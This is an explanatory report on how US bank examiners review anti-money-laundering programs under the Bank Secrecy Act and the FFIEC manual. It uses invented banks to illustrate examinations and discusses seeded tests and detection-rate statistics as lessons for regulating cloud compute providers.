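# How bank examiners supervise anti-money-laundering programs, and what compute regulators could borrow

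## What the law asks of a bank, and who checks

Banks in the United States must watch for money laundering by their customers and report what they suspect to the government. This duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended many times since. Each bank runs an anti-money-laundering (AML) program, which consists of the written policies, controls, staff, training and tests it uses to look for laundering. Government examiners visit regularly, go through the bank's records and judge whether the program is good enough.

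Money laundering means running the proceeds of crime through transactions until they look like lawful income. The bank agencies agree on common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual their examiners follow. The manual's *Introduction* divides laundering into three steps, which can overlap. In placement, the criminal gets the money into the financial system, for instance by splitting cash into small deposits. Layering moves the money through a series of accounts, often at several banks, to make it hard to trace. Integration gives it a plausible source, such as the resale of a building the launderer bought earlier. The law also covers terrorist financing, where the money may come from a lawful source and only its purpose is criminal.

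### The duties

In 1970 Congress mainly wanted a paper trail, and some of a bank's duties still serve that purpose. It must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more, and it must report large cash transactions even when nobody suspects anything. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, explains in *Reporting and Recordkeeping* that an institution must file a currency transaction report within 15 days if one person deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

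Criminals can keep each deposit under the limit, a practice called structuring. In 1986 Congress made structuring and knowingly helping to launder money crimes, and told banks to set up procedures for complying with the BSA. In January 1987 the federal bank agencies issued rules requiring every bank to have a compliance program. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, strengthened the rules on identifying customers and extended the compliance-program requirement well beyond banks.

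These later duties call for judgment. A bank must first identify its customers, using procedures that give it reasonable grounds to believe it knows their true identities. It must then understand them through customer due diligence, loosely called "know your customer." Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the bank gathers enough information to understand the purpose of the relationship, draws up a risk profile of the customer and keeps monitoring the account.

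The profile matters because a transaction is rarely odd in itself. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* gives the example of a check-cashing shop. Such a shop should withdraw cash from the bank, since it hands cash to the people whose checks it buys. If it keeps depositing large sums of cash instead, something may be wrong. A system that compares the shop only with its own past would miss this if the shop had behaved that way from the start.

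Monitoring can be as simple as a teller mentioning a strange deposit to the compliance staff. Many banks also review printed or electronic reports of large transactions by hand, and big banks typically run software that applies many rules at once or compares each customer with similar ones. The settings greatly affect what gets caught. FFIEC describes a bank whose filter for structuring reacts only when cash transactions pass $10,000 in a day, which would miss people who structure their transactions to stay just below that amount. The agencies leave the exact settings to each bank, and they wrote in answers published by NCUA (2025) that the extent of monitoring should match the bank's level of risk.

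When the bank finds something it cannot explain, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. It must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect that they may involve laundering or other illegal activity, or an attempt to evade the BSA. It must also report transactions of that size that have no apparent lawful purpose or do not fit the customer, if it has looked at the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. For other crimes, the threshold is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it cannot. The bank must report crimes by its own insiders whatever the amount.

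A bank generally has 30 calendar days after first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report, according to the law firm Willkie's guide *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs)*, though the clock may start only after a reasonable time to look into an alert. Federal law shields the bank from civil suits over what it reports and forbids it to reveal that a report exists. The bank agencies and FinCEN restated the limits of that ban on September 2, 2026. According to the summary of their statement in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank may still ask a customer where the money came from, or explain that it closed an account over suspected fraud.

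The agencies acknowledge in the manual that a bank cannot, in practice, detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. They tell examiners to focus on the bank's policies and processes, and to review individual filing decisions to check how well those processes work.

### The parts of a program

In 1992 Congress listed the minimum parts of a program, known in the field as the "four pillars": internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and training. FinCEN later added customer due diligence, sometimes called the fifth pillar, according to its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The bank must put the program in writing, and its board of directors must approve it and record the approval in the minutes. Under FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, what the staff do must also match the written program.

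**Internal controls** are the bank's policies and procedures for following the rules. For example, an employee who fills in a suspicious activity report should generally not decide whether to file it, according to FFIEC's *BSA/AML Internal Controls*. The program also has to keep working when an employee resigns or the bank reorganizes, and the bank has to tell its board about failures and about the reports it files.

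**Independent testing** is an audit of the program. Internal auditors or an outside firm may do it, and a small bank may use its own qualified staff if they have no part in the work they are testing. A consultant who wrote the bank's policies should not test them. The tester reads a sample of reports, checks that the computer systems capture the right transactions, and tells the board what is wrong. No rule sets how often a bank must test, but FFIEC's *BSA/AML Independent Testing* gives every 12 to 18 months as an example.

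**The BSA compliance officer** runs the program from day to day. The board must appoint the officer, but that alone does not satisfy examiners, who also check whether the officer has enough staff, working systems, and enough independence from the parts of the bank that bring in revenue. The officer needs authority, whatever the job title. One sign of authority, according to FFIEC's *BSA Compliance Officer*, is that senior managers seek the officer's views on the risks of a new product or a new kind of customer.

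**Training** depends on the job. Tellers learn to spot suspicious cash transactions, and loan officers learn how criminals launder money through loans. Directors need only the basics. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Training* includes directors because a board that does not understand the BSA will struggle to oversee the program or give it enough resources. The bank keeps course materials and attendance records, and examiners can ask for both.

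For **customer due diligence**, the bank keeps a file on each customer that records their expected activity and risk rating. Staff consult it when an alert comes up. If the customer is a company, the file must also name its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it.

### Who writes the rules and who visits

Congress gave authority over the BSA to the Secretary of the Treasury, who delegated it to FinCEN. FinCEN writes the regulations, receives the reports and can bring civil enforcement cases. It relies on the agencies that already supervise banks to examine them. Under *31 CFR 1010.810 Enforcement*, both FinCEN and those agencies may examine "any books, papers, records, or other data" relevant to the reporting and recordkeeping rules.

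Which agency sends the examiners depends on the bank's charter, its license to operate:

| Agency | Institutions it examines |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks and federal savings associations |
| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state-chartered banks with federal deposit insurance |
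| NCUA | Federally insured credit unions |
| State banking agencies | Institutions with a charter from that state, often together with a federal agency |

The federal agency must by statute review the BSA program each time it examines an insured institution, even if the bank has a clean record. Examiners also review the bank's compliance with economic sanctions, which another Treasury office administers under separate laws.

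FinCEN is in charge of the law, but most of the examiners who inspect banks work for other agencies. Each bank agency has its own program rule, and a bank that complies with its regulator's rule also satisfies FinCEN's. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a new program rule that would give it a larger role in supervision.

### Examination, audit, investigation, license

An examination is a recurring official review, carried out under a legal power to see the firm's records, and it requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. People often confuse it with an audit because examiners and auditors may read the same files and ask the same questions. But an auditor works for the bank and reports to its board, while an examiner works for the government and also reviews the auditor's work, including the working papers and whether the auditor was independent.

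The bank also cannot refuse to be examined. Under a statute that the Federal Reserve reproduces, a national bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day if one of its affiliates turns an examiner away or withholds information. The PATRIOT Act gave banks 120 hours to answer certain requests from regulators.

An investigation concerns something specific that may have gone wrong. At the OCC, a formal investigation begins with an order from the Comptroller, who heads the agency, or from a delegate. The rule on these investigations, *Sec. 19.180 Scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, expressly leaves the OCC's power to examine banks unchanged. Examiners can therefore visit a bank that nobody suspects of anything, and most of what they learn about ordinary practice depends on their being able to do so.

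An agency makes a licensing decision when someone applies to open a bank or merge two of them, whereas it examines banks every year or two. The two processes are connected because, since the PATRIOT Act, federal agencies have had to consider a bank's AML record when it applies to merge with or acquire another. A weak program can therefore delay a bank's plans to grow even if the bank is never fined.

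### Customer due diligence at the end of 2026

FinCEN wrote the current due diligence rule in 2016 and is now revising it. Two changes from 2026 are easy to confuse because both concern company owners. One affects what companies tell the government about their owners, and the other affects what banks ask companies about them.

The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 permanently exempts US companies. Morrison Foerster notes that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they must report only their non-US owners.

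Banks must still identify the owners of their clients. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, noted that the government was preparing new rules on how banks do this, even though it had already eliminated most ownership reporting by the companies themselves. A bank that opens an account for a US company now has to rely on what the company tells it and whatever it can check elsewhere, without a current federal filing to compare.

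FinCEN published its proposal on November 17, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it would make three changes:

- A bank would no longer have to collect ownership information again each time an existing company customer opens another account. FinCEN had already granted this relief by order earlier in the year, and the American Bankers Association supported it, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports.
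- The rule would confirm that a bank may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it.
- A bank could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, a tax number for people without a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number.

The last two carry out an executive order by President Trump that links unlawful immigration to financial crime. FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal, and its chairman, Travis Hill, said that more flexibility would let banks focus on the greatest threats. WilmerHale calls the immigration provisions politically controversial and advises banks to proceed carefully because Congress, the states or a later administration may ask why a bank collected the information and whether it went to immigration enforcement. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Until FinCEN issues a final rule, the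 2016 rule applies, along with the relief from repeat collection.

### Why compare banks with cloud companies

A few companies rent out the machines on which developers build powerful AI, and some proposals would make them screen their customers as banks do. A cloud company would have to find out who is renting a large amount of computing power, who is behind that customer and perhaps what the machines are for. As in banking, the government would rely on a private firm that deals directly with the customer, and someone would have to judge whether the firm was screening properly. Bank agencies have required compliance programs since 1987, so anyone drafting such a rule for computing power can learn from a long record that includes failures.

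## How an examination runs, step by step

Examiners at all the bank agencies follow the *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual*, which most people in the field call the FFIEC manual.

### Why the agencies wanted one manual

Before 2005 each agency had its own procedures, which looked similar on paper but which examiners could apply very differently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 138 examinations in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2006). The agencies differed most over transaction testing, in which an examiner checks a sample of real accounts, alerts or reports against the bank's own procedures. The Federal Reserve required some testing in every examination, and GAO found a record of it in 17 of 18. The other agencies let examiners decide whether to test at smaller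 institutions, and GAO found less testing there. GAO cautioned that its sample was too small to represent all examinations.

Examiners also used different terms for apparently similar problems, such as "violation," "weakness," "deficiency" or "exception." In 2004 about a third of state banking departments reported that they did not examine for BSA compliance. Meanwhile, several banks had paid large penalties in well-publicized cases, and congressional committees were questioning how quickly regulators acted.

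The agencies released the manual on June 30, 2005, and FFIEC (2005) presented it as a step toward applying the law consistently. The manual also required all examiners, for the first time, to do some transaction testing in every examination, even at low-risk banks.

### What it contains, and its legal status

Most chapters pair an overview of the subject with numbered procedures for the examiner to carry out. After an introduction, four chapters follow the order of an examination. The examiner plans the work with the help of "Scoping and Planning" and studies where the bank is exposed to laundering under "BSA/AML Risk Assessment." The chapter on reviewing the program itself is "Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program," and the last of the four, on reaching and reporting a judgment, is "Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam." Examiners use these four at every bank. They choose from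 the remaining chapters according to what the bank does:

- "Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements" covers specific legal duties, such as identifying customers and reporting suspicious activity.
- "Office of Foreign Assets Control" covers economic sanctions.
- "Program Structures" deals with how banking groups organize their programs.
- "Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing" covers particular products and customers, including charities and the owners of independent cash machines.
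- The appendices hold working tools, among them a list of items for the examiner's request letter.

The manual instructs examiners and creates no duties for banks. When the agencies updated it in 2021, they wrote that it "does not establish requirements for banks" because those requirements come from statutes and regulations (ABA Banking Journal, 2021). The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) points to an earlier statement by the regulators that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and cannot be the basis of an enforcement action. An examiner who cites a bank for a violation must therefore identify the rule it broke, such as the one that requires internal controls.

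### How the manual changed

In *Top 10 Questions and Answers from August 2005 Outreach Events*, written for bankers, the agencies promised to update the manual every year, but they soon fell behind. Since 2014 they have replaced it piece by piece, and FFIEC (2026) logs those changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | First edition, about 300 pages |
| 2006, 2007, 2010 | Revised editions |
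| November 2014 | Revised edition, about 440 pages |
| May 2018 | Revised section on customer due diligence and a new one on beneficial owners |
| April 2020 | Rewrite of the four chapters that examiners use at every bank |
| February, June and December 2021 | Updates on customer identification, cash reports, foreign accounts, charities and some other topics |
| August 2023 | Reorganized sections on foreign banks, private banking and information sharing, with no change in the legal requirements |
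| February 2026 | Removal of references to reputation risk from five sections |

The 2020 rewrite of the examination manual mattered most. Mayer Brown noted long-standing concerns that the manual did not clearly separate legal requirements from supervisors' expectations. The agencies said the new text would make that distinction clear, according to Orrick's *FFIEC updates BSA/AML examination manual* (2020). They also wanted examiners to focus on each bank's particular risks, as the agencies had agreed in a joint statement in July 2019.

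The 2007 edition of the manual, in a passage that FDIC's *Independent Testing* (2008) reproduces, called it "a sound practice" to test the program independently every 12 to 18 months. The current text offers that interval only as an example. The agencies also reworded the examination's purpose. An older version of the manual on FFIEC's website had examiners assess a program's "effectiveness," whereas they now assess its "adequacy."

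The regulators have not finished the rewrite. In 2020 they said they would revise the other sections later, but the log lists only one change to the chapter on suspicious activity reporting, the deletion of references to reputation risk. The rest of the chapter was written before the regulators began separating legal requirements from their own expectations, even though reporting suspicious activity is the duty that depends most on a bank's judgment.

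Reputation risk is the danger that bad publicity, for instance about a customer, will harm the bank. The agencies listed it in their 2005 answers among the reasons for spotting suspicious transactions. FFIEC gave no reason in the log for removing it, but the OCC had announced in March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for this risk.

### An invented bank: the request letter and the risk profile

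Tern River Bank is an invented bank with $9 billion in assets. It has a state charter and has not joined the Federal Reserve System, so the FDIC examines it. Eighteen months ago it bought a smaller bank whose customers include importers and exporters that send and receive international payments. The steps below come from the manual.

Before the visit, the examiner sends a request letter. FFIEC's *Appendix H* has a very long list of possible items, but FFIEC tells examiners to request only what fits the bank and the planned review. From Tern River, the examiner requests the compliance officer's place in the organization chart, the board minutes that approve the program, and the latest audit with its working papers. The letter also covers the rules in the monitoring software, a log of criminal subpoenas, and the files on activity that the bank considered reporting but did not. Some of the requested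 items are records of possible failures, such as a list of accounts for which the bank never finished verifying the customer's identity and the names of employees who missed required training.

The examiner also uses information the bank does not supply. FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* describes a FinCEN database that holds every report a bank has filed. There the examiner sees that Tern River filed 520 suspicious activity reports in the year before the purchase and 390 last year, even though the bank had grown. A large change in a bank's own filings deserves an explanation, so the examiner makes a note to look for one. The agencies set no quotas, however, and an examiner should not criticize a bank solely for filing fewer reports than similar banks.

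The examiner next reviews the bank's own risk assessment, which describes where laundering could occur among its products, customers and locations. The bank can choose the method and format, and it has no fixed schedule for updates, as the consultancy Sia Partners points out. Tern River wrote its assessment before the purchase and left out foreign wire transfers, which makes it inadequate, so the examiner must prepare a new one for the bank. The inadequate assessment may also lead to a finding, since FFIEC lists failure to assess risk properly among the causes of violations.

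The examiner can now write the plan. It includes the four chapters that apply at every bank, plus procedures for suspicious activity reporting, customer due diligence and funds transfers. The plan must explain how much testing the examiner intends to do and why. If something unexpected turns up later, the examiner can widen the plan but must record the reason.

### Reviewing the program and testing real accounts

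At the bank, the examiner first compares the written program with what employees do. The board approved Tern River's program and recorded the approval in its minutes, so the bank passes that check. But the training records show that all 14 employees in the acquired bank's wire department missed the course that the training policy requires. The examiner would probably treat one teller's missed session as a minor lapse, but a whole department missing the course suggests that Tern River never extended its program to the business it bought.

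To check how the bank handles suspicious activity, the examiner follows one alert from the software to the final decision. The examiner finds that the compliance staff have a backlog and that last year they made the software less sensitive to reduce the number of alerts. Under FFIEC's examination procedures, a bank should not set the number of alerts solely to suit its existing staff. The change probably explains the fall in reports and may lead to a finding about both staffing and controls.

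Then the examiner picks 40 customers, using the wire records, the bank's list of higher-risk accounts and the subpoenas, and records which accounts were chosen and how. For each customer, the examiner reads the account-opening documents, the due diligence file and two to three months of statements, and may look at individual checks or transfers. This lets the examiner notice unusual activity that never produced an alert.

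Six of the 40 accounts look unusual, and the software had flagged three of them. The bank can explain two of the other three. One belongs to a furniture importer whose payments tripled after it won a contract to supply hotels, and the other to a customer who had sold a warehouse. The last account belongs to a small phone shop that received $600,000 in two months from companies in four countries and sent nearly all of it on within days. Nobody at the bank can give a reasonable explanation, so the bank should have filed a report.

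The examiner then looks for the cause and finds that Tern River never connected the acquired bank's wire system to its monitoring software, so the software could not have flagged any of these three accounts. The importer did nothing suspicious, but its account is still evidence of the gap.

The examiner also reads a sample of decisions not to file and checks whether the bank documented a reasonable basis for each. In a sample of filed reports, the examiner checks whether each narrative explains why the activity was suspicious. The examiner then compares the currency transaction reports with the bank's internal list of large cash transactions. If a bank has no suitable list, FFIEC's *Appendix O* suggests requesting all cash transactions of $7,000 or more, which the examiner can sort by customer, branch or teller. A cutoff below the $10,000 reporting threshold can also reveal structuring. At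 Tern River, the examiner finds that the bank filed two of 300 currency reports late.

### The exit meeting and the report

The examiner must now decide how serious each problem is. FFIEC's *Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam* separates isolated or technical violations from systemic or repeat ones. An isolated violation is a limited lapse within an otherwise adequate system, like Tern River's two late currency reports. Banks normally correct such lapses in the course of business. If Tern River regularly filed late, the violations could be systemic.

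The missing wire data is much more serious. To decide whether a problem is systemic, examiners consider how many violations they found relative to the bank's activity, whether the violations share a cause, and whether they weaken the monitoring of suspicious activity. Software errors can also be systemic. Even a few violations can be systemic if they are severe enough. At Tern River, a single error left a whole line of business without automated monitoring.

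This also affects how the examiner treats the missed report on the phone shop. The agencies cite a violation of the reporting rule when a missed report reveals a systemic breakdown, forms part of a pattern, or is significant or egregious in itself. The examiner might not have cited Tern River if its controls had been working and an analyst had made one poor decision, but here the missed report is evidence of a systemic breakdown.

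At the exit meeting, the examiner reviews the preliminary conclusions with the bank's managers. The managers can correct a factual mistake or produce a document the examiner has not seen, and both sides discuss what the bank needs to fix. Inside the agency, the examiner discusses the findings with the colleague in charge, and with the legal staff if enforcement looks possible.

The written report states whether the program as a whole is adequate. For each significant problem, the examiner describes its nature, duration and severity, and what the bank must do about it. Under FFIEC's procedures for closing an examination, the examiner also notes whether the bank or its auditor had already found the problem. Minor points can stay in the working papers. Tern River's board must hear about the missing wire data, because examiners bring every systemic violation to the board's attention. The agency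 can then let the bank correct the problem under ordinary supervision or take enforcement action. According to an FDIC update described by JD Supra, the vast majority of banks the FDIC supervises fix their deficiencies without a formal action.

### How much to test, and when to trust the auditor

The FFIEC sets no formula for sample size. Examiners test more when they see weak monitoring, past problems, a recent merger or a poor audit, and less at a small bank with simple business. They generally test different areas from one examination to the next, but may return to an area where they found problems.

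Examiners can do much less work in areas that the bank's independent testing has already covered well. The examiner must first confirm that the auditor was independent and that the audit covered all the relevant risks. Tern River's auditor had compared a large sample of currency reports with the underlying transactions, so the examiner could keep that part short. But the auditor had never sampled foreign wires. If the examiner had accepted the whole audit because the currency work was good, foreign wires would have gone untested in the examination too.

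The minimum requirement for testing transactions has loosened since 2005. At first, examiners had to test transactions in every examination, though they could do this while reviewing the bank's audit. The current manual requires "some testing" in each examination cycle, which can be an analytical review. This usually means studying reports without opening individual customer files.

The OCC went further in OCC's *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025), which apply to examinations that began on or after February 1, 2026. They cover banks with up to $30 billion in assets, according to the law firm Davis Polk. OCC (2025) gave two reasons for the change: community banks generally present a low risk of money laundering, and the existing minimum procedures were "unduly burdensome" and of limited benefit. The new procedures give examiners more discretion in three ways:

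- They can rely on an audit area by area. The OCC's own example is an examiner who accepts the auditor's work on currency reports but not on suspicious activity monitoring.
- They can carry forward satisfactory conclusions about training and the compliance officer from the previous examination, but not twice in a row. They cannot do so if the bank's risks, staffing or operations have changed materially, or if the audit or the current examination has turned up relevant problems.
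- They can decide whether to test transactions at all or to limit themselves to analytical and other reviews. The OCC leaves out the manual's sentence that some testing must take place in every cycle.

If Tern River had a national charter, it would be small enough to qualify for a lighter examination. Because of its recent purchase, the examiner still couldn't carry forward the old conclusion about training, and could still notice the fall in reports. But an examiner who read only the bank's monitoring reports would probably miss the phone shop, because the software had produced no report about it. A lighter examination is a reasonable way to save effort at a stable bank whose auditor does good work, but an examiner may wrongly judge a bank to be stable.

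Davis Polk (2025) found that the procedures mostly restate the manual and did not expect them to change supervision dramatically. The firm thought the effect would depend on how examiners used their new discretion. At the time, the other federal agencies had published nothing comparable.

### Do banks treat the manual as law?

The law firm Winston & Strawn's *FFIEC Updates BSA/AML Examination Manual* (2020) calls the manual the industry's "bible" and notes confusion over which of its standards are only recommendations. A 2018 Indiana Bankers Association course told bankers that they must know the manual because it sets out the regulators' "specific requirements and expectations." The agencies tried in 2020 to separate requirements from recommendations. But in June 2026, Compliance Alliance's *BSA/AML/OFAC Regulatory Requirements Audit Worksheet* (2026) still offered banks a way to check their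 compliance with "regulatory requirements as found in the FFIEC BSA/AML Manual," and its entry for the governing rule named the manual itself.

These sources show how lawyers, trainers and vendors present the manual to banks, but not how many banks follow it line by line. Still, a compliance officer who knows what the examiner will check has good reason to prepare for it. A commentator quoted by Compliance Week in 2005 welcomed the manual because banks could now understand what they "have to have in place."

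The agencies have said from the start that the manual creates no new rules. FinCEN's *Questions and Answers on the BSA/AML Examination Manual* described the first edition as a compilation of existing requirements, supervisory expectations and sound practices. But mixing the three makes it hard for a bank to know what it can safely leave out. The federal banking agencies and FinCEN (2005) also encouraged banks to use the manual. In the cover letter, they told compliance staff to "review this Manual carefully" to make sure they were handling their duties properly.

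The old advice on how often to audit could work almost like a requirement. Retread (2010) explained on a bankers' forum, in *Frequency of BSA/AML Independent Testing*, that the interval of 12 to 18 months was "suggested" and not "required." That was correct, but a bank that tested less often still had to expect an examiner to ask why.

The current text gives the agencies a better defense. It reminds examiners that banks have flexibility in designing their programs, and that minor weaknesses and technical violations do not by themselves make a program inadequate. Banks can also cite such passages. In an appeal summarized by OCC (2020), a bank disputed a violation of the internal controls rule partly by arguing that the manual allowed it flexibility.

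The manual is not law, but banks may well treat it as if it were. The law requires controls that are "reasonably designed," and examiners use the manual to judge what is reasonable. A bank can depart from the manual if it can justify its own approach, but following the manual is usually easier to defend.

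## Judging the program or judging the result

The examiner at Tern River Bank learned a good deal about how the bank looked for laundering but very little about how much of it the bank caught. One suspicious phone shop turned up in a sample of 40 accounts, and the examiner had no way to estimate how much criminal money had passed through the rest.

An examiner could judge four different things about a bank:

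| | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Would the program deal with this bank's risks if everyone followed it? | Written policies, risk assessment, software rules |
| Implementation | Do the staff and systems do what the program prescribes? | Training records, backlogs, samples of accounts and alerts |
| Output | What does the bank produce? | Number and quality of suspicious activity reports |
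| Outcome | Does the bank detect or deter crime? | Convictions, seized money, tests with a known answer |

A bank can do well on one of these and badly on another. A suspicious activity report about a florist who turns out to be honest still counts as output. Deterrence is an outcome, but it doesn't show up in the bank's files, because a launderer who thinks the bank is too risky never opens an account there.

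### Two invented banks

Alder Bank keeps perfect files. Its board approves the program every January, all 600 employees pass the training course, and analysts close each alert within ten days and record their reasons. Its monitoring software looks for cash deposits just under $10,000, and last year the bank filed 400 reports about them, nearly all on restaurants and shops whose cash was lawfully earned. Meanwhile, a fraud ring moved $30 million through Alder in payments between companies, backed by invoices for goods that nobody shipped. The software raised no alert because the payments matched the business the companies had described when they opened their accounts.

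Birch Bank's written program is six years old. A third of its training records are missing, and its analysts rarely record why they decided not to file a report. But two of those analysts used to investigate fraud for the state police. They call branch managers about unusual accounts, and they know which local construction firms have no construction workers. Birch filed 45 reports last year, and prosecutors used nine of them in cases that ended in convictions.

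Alder does well on implementation and output but has produced no outcome. Its design flaw is hard to see on paper because the risk assessment discusses payments between companies and gives a plausible reason for rating them low risk. An examiner would have to sample the right accounts to find it. Birch has a poor design, patchy implementation and a small output, but a good outcome.

An examiner who followed the FFIEC manual would probably pass Alder and criticize Birch. The criticism of Birch is partly justified. If the two former investigators leave, their successors will find no record of how they worked, and the nine convictions don't show how many launderers the two missed. A program review partly forecasts whether a bank will still be able to detect crime next year, and Birch might not be. The examiner would be wrong to pass Alder, because passing it assumes the bank will keep detecting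 crime, and it has never detected any.

### Why examiners settled on the program

The statute points examiners toward judging the program rather than the result. It requires banks to maintain procedures "reasonably designed to assure and monitor" compliance, as FinCEN (2026) notes in its proposal for a new program rule, so a bank can meet the standard and still miss a launderer.

Judging outcomes directly is hard because nobody knows how much laundering passes through a bank. A bank's detection rate is the amount it catches divided by that total. Suppose a bank reports customers who laundered $20 million. It caught 80 percent if the total was $25 million and 1 percent if the total was $2 billion, but its files would look the same in both cases.

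Even the first number is uncertain, because a report records a suspicion and the police may take years to find out whether it was right. The bank often hears nothing back. The lawmakers' explanatory statement for the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 called for more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement, but that feedback would still arrive late. An examiner who visits every 12 to 18 months and waits for convictions could be judging software that the bank has already replaced.

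Punishing banks for every launderer they missed could also be unfair, because it would penalize some of them for failing to catch a skillful criminal. Banks could protect themselves by reporting nearly everyone or turning away whole groups of customers. Several commenters on an earlier version of FinCEN's rule asked for assurance that "effective" would not mean "perfect."

Program adequacy is a reasonable substitute under these conditions because an examiner can assess it in a few weeks and the bank can fix any problems found. Its weakness is that a bank like Alder can pass examinations for years.

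### Tests with a known answer

Seeded tests avoid the problem of not knowing how many suspicious events occurred. The tester sends disguised customers or transactions through a firm's controls and, knowing how many were sent, can calculate the share the firm caught.

The tester first has to decide what counts as a catch. It could be an alert from the software, an analyst's decision to look further, or a finished draft of a report, and the same bank may score very differently on each. The analysts must not know about the test, but a few senior people at the bank need to know so that they can stop a report about an invented customer before it reaches the police.

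The best-known test of this kind involved corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to find out who their clients are, because a launderer with an untraceable company can open bank accounts in its name. In *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 paper later expanded into a book, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them. Sharman said in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) that they were frustrated by how poorly anyone measured whether such rules worked.

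Researchers invented 21 customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, in two or three rounds, according to *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by the research network EGAP. Some of the customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random so that a difference in the replies would reflect the email and not the kind of firm that received it.

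Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity document at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. When a journalist from the US broadcaster NPR approached firms in 2012, one in Belize asked for the required identification, while one in Delaware set up a company without asking anything, as Sharman recounts in Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

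The percentages are hard to interpret because a firm that asked for nothing in its first reply might have asked before completing a sale, and a firm that never replied may have spotted a suspicious customer or ignored an unknown sender. But the experiment recorded how firms treated a risky stranger when they did not know anyone was watching, which a review of their files could not have shown. EGAP concludes that compliance seems to depend heavily on how vigilantly governments regulate and audit these firms, which supports examining them as well as testing them.

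The method can also test what makes firms comply. *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), a study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, added a randomly chosen passage to each request. Some passages mentioned international law, the threat of penalties or norms of proper behavior, and others were placebos. The study again found a substantial number of firms willing to break the rules.

Governments can run seeded tests too. In 2007 GAO told Congress that its investigators had invented a company and obtained a license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which never visited the company's premises. They had also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when it announced a site visit. Two applications were too few to estimate a failure rate, but they revealed the lack of a site visit, which was enough to act on.

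### What 24 catches out of 30 can tell an examiner

Suppose a tester sends 30 disguised transactions through a bank and the bank catches 24. The estimated detection rate is 80 percent, but the bank might have been lucky or unlucky, so the examiner also needs a range of plausible rates.

The usual exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced this result. If the bank's true rate were about 61 percent, it would catch 24 or more out of 30 only 2.5 percent of the time, and if the rate were about 92 percent, it would catch 24 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Those two rates are the ends of the 95 percent interval. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the bank is equally likely to catch each one.

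This is enough to rule out that the bank catches only half of such transactions, or nearly all of them, but not enough to rank banks. A competitor that caught 27 of 30 would have an interval of about 73 to 98 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first bank's. Even a bank that caught all 30 could have a true rate as low as 88 percent. With 240 catches in 300 tests, the interval would shrink to about 75 to 84 percent, but creating 300 convincing fake transactions would take a lot of work, and bank staff would probably notice the testing.

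More tests reduce the role of chance, but they do not correct a badly chosen set of transactions. Suppose 15 of the 30 transactions were cash deposits just below the reporting limit, and Alder Bank caught all of them. The other 15 were payments on false invoices, and it caught nine. The overall figure of 80 percent then depends on the tester's decision to use equal numbers of each, and the bank could score 100 percent on a test made up entirely of cash deposits.

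The score also ignores false alarms. A bank that flags every customer will catch all 30 tests but overwhelm its analysts, so a good test also includes some harmless transactions. Even a bank that scores 80 percent may catch a smaller share of real laundering, because criminals may use methods that the tester never thought of or have help from an employee.

An examiner would probably learn more from the six misses than from the rate. If the transactions never reached the software, the bank has a data problem. If the software raised alerts and an analyst dismissed them, the cause may be training or workload. In either case, the bank has a specific problem to fix, whatever the true rate is.

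### Replayed cases and country ratings

A bank can also test its current software by running the old transactions of customers convicted of laundering through it. The bank checks whether an alert appears and how soon, because an alert is less useful once the money has left the country.

Replaying old cases uses the behavior of real criminals and doesn't require deceiving the staff. But these criminals were caught, so they may have been easier to catch than most. A bank can also adjust its software until it flags every old case without getting any better at finding new ones. The tester can guard against this by withholding some cases until the bank has finished adjusting the software.

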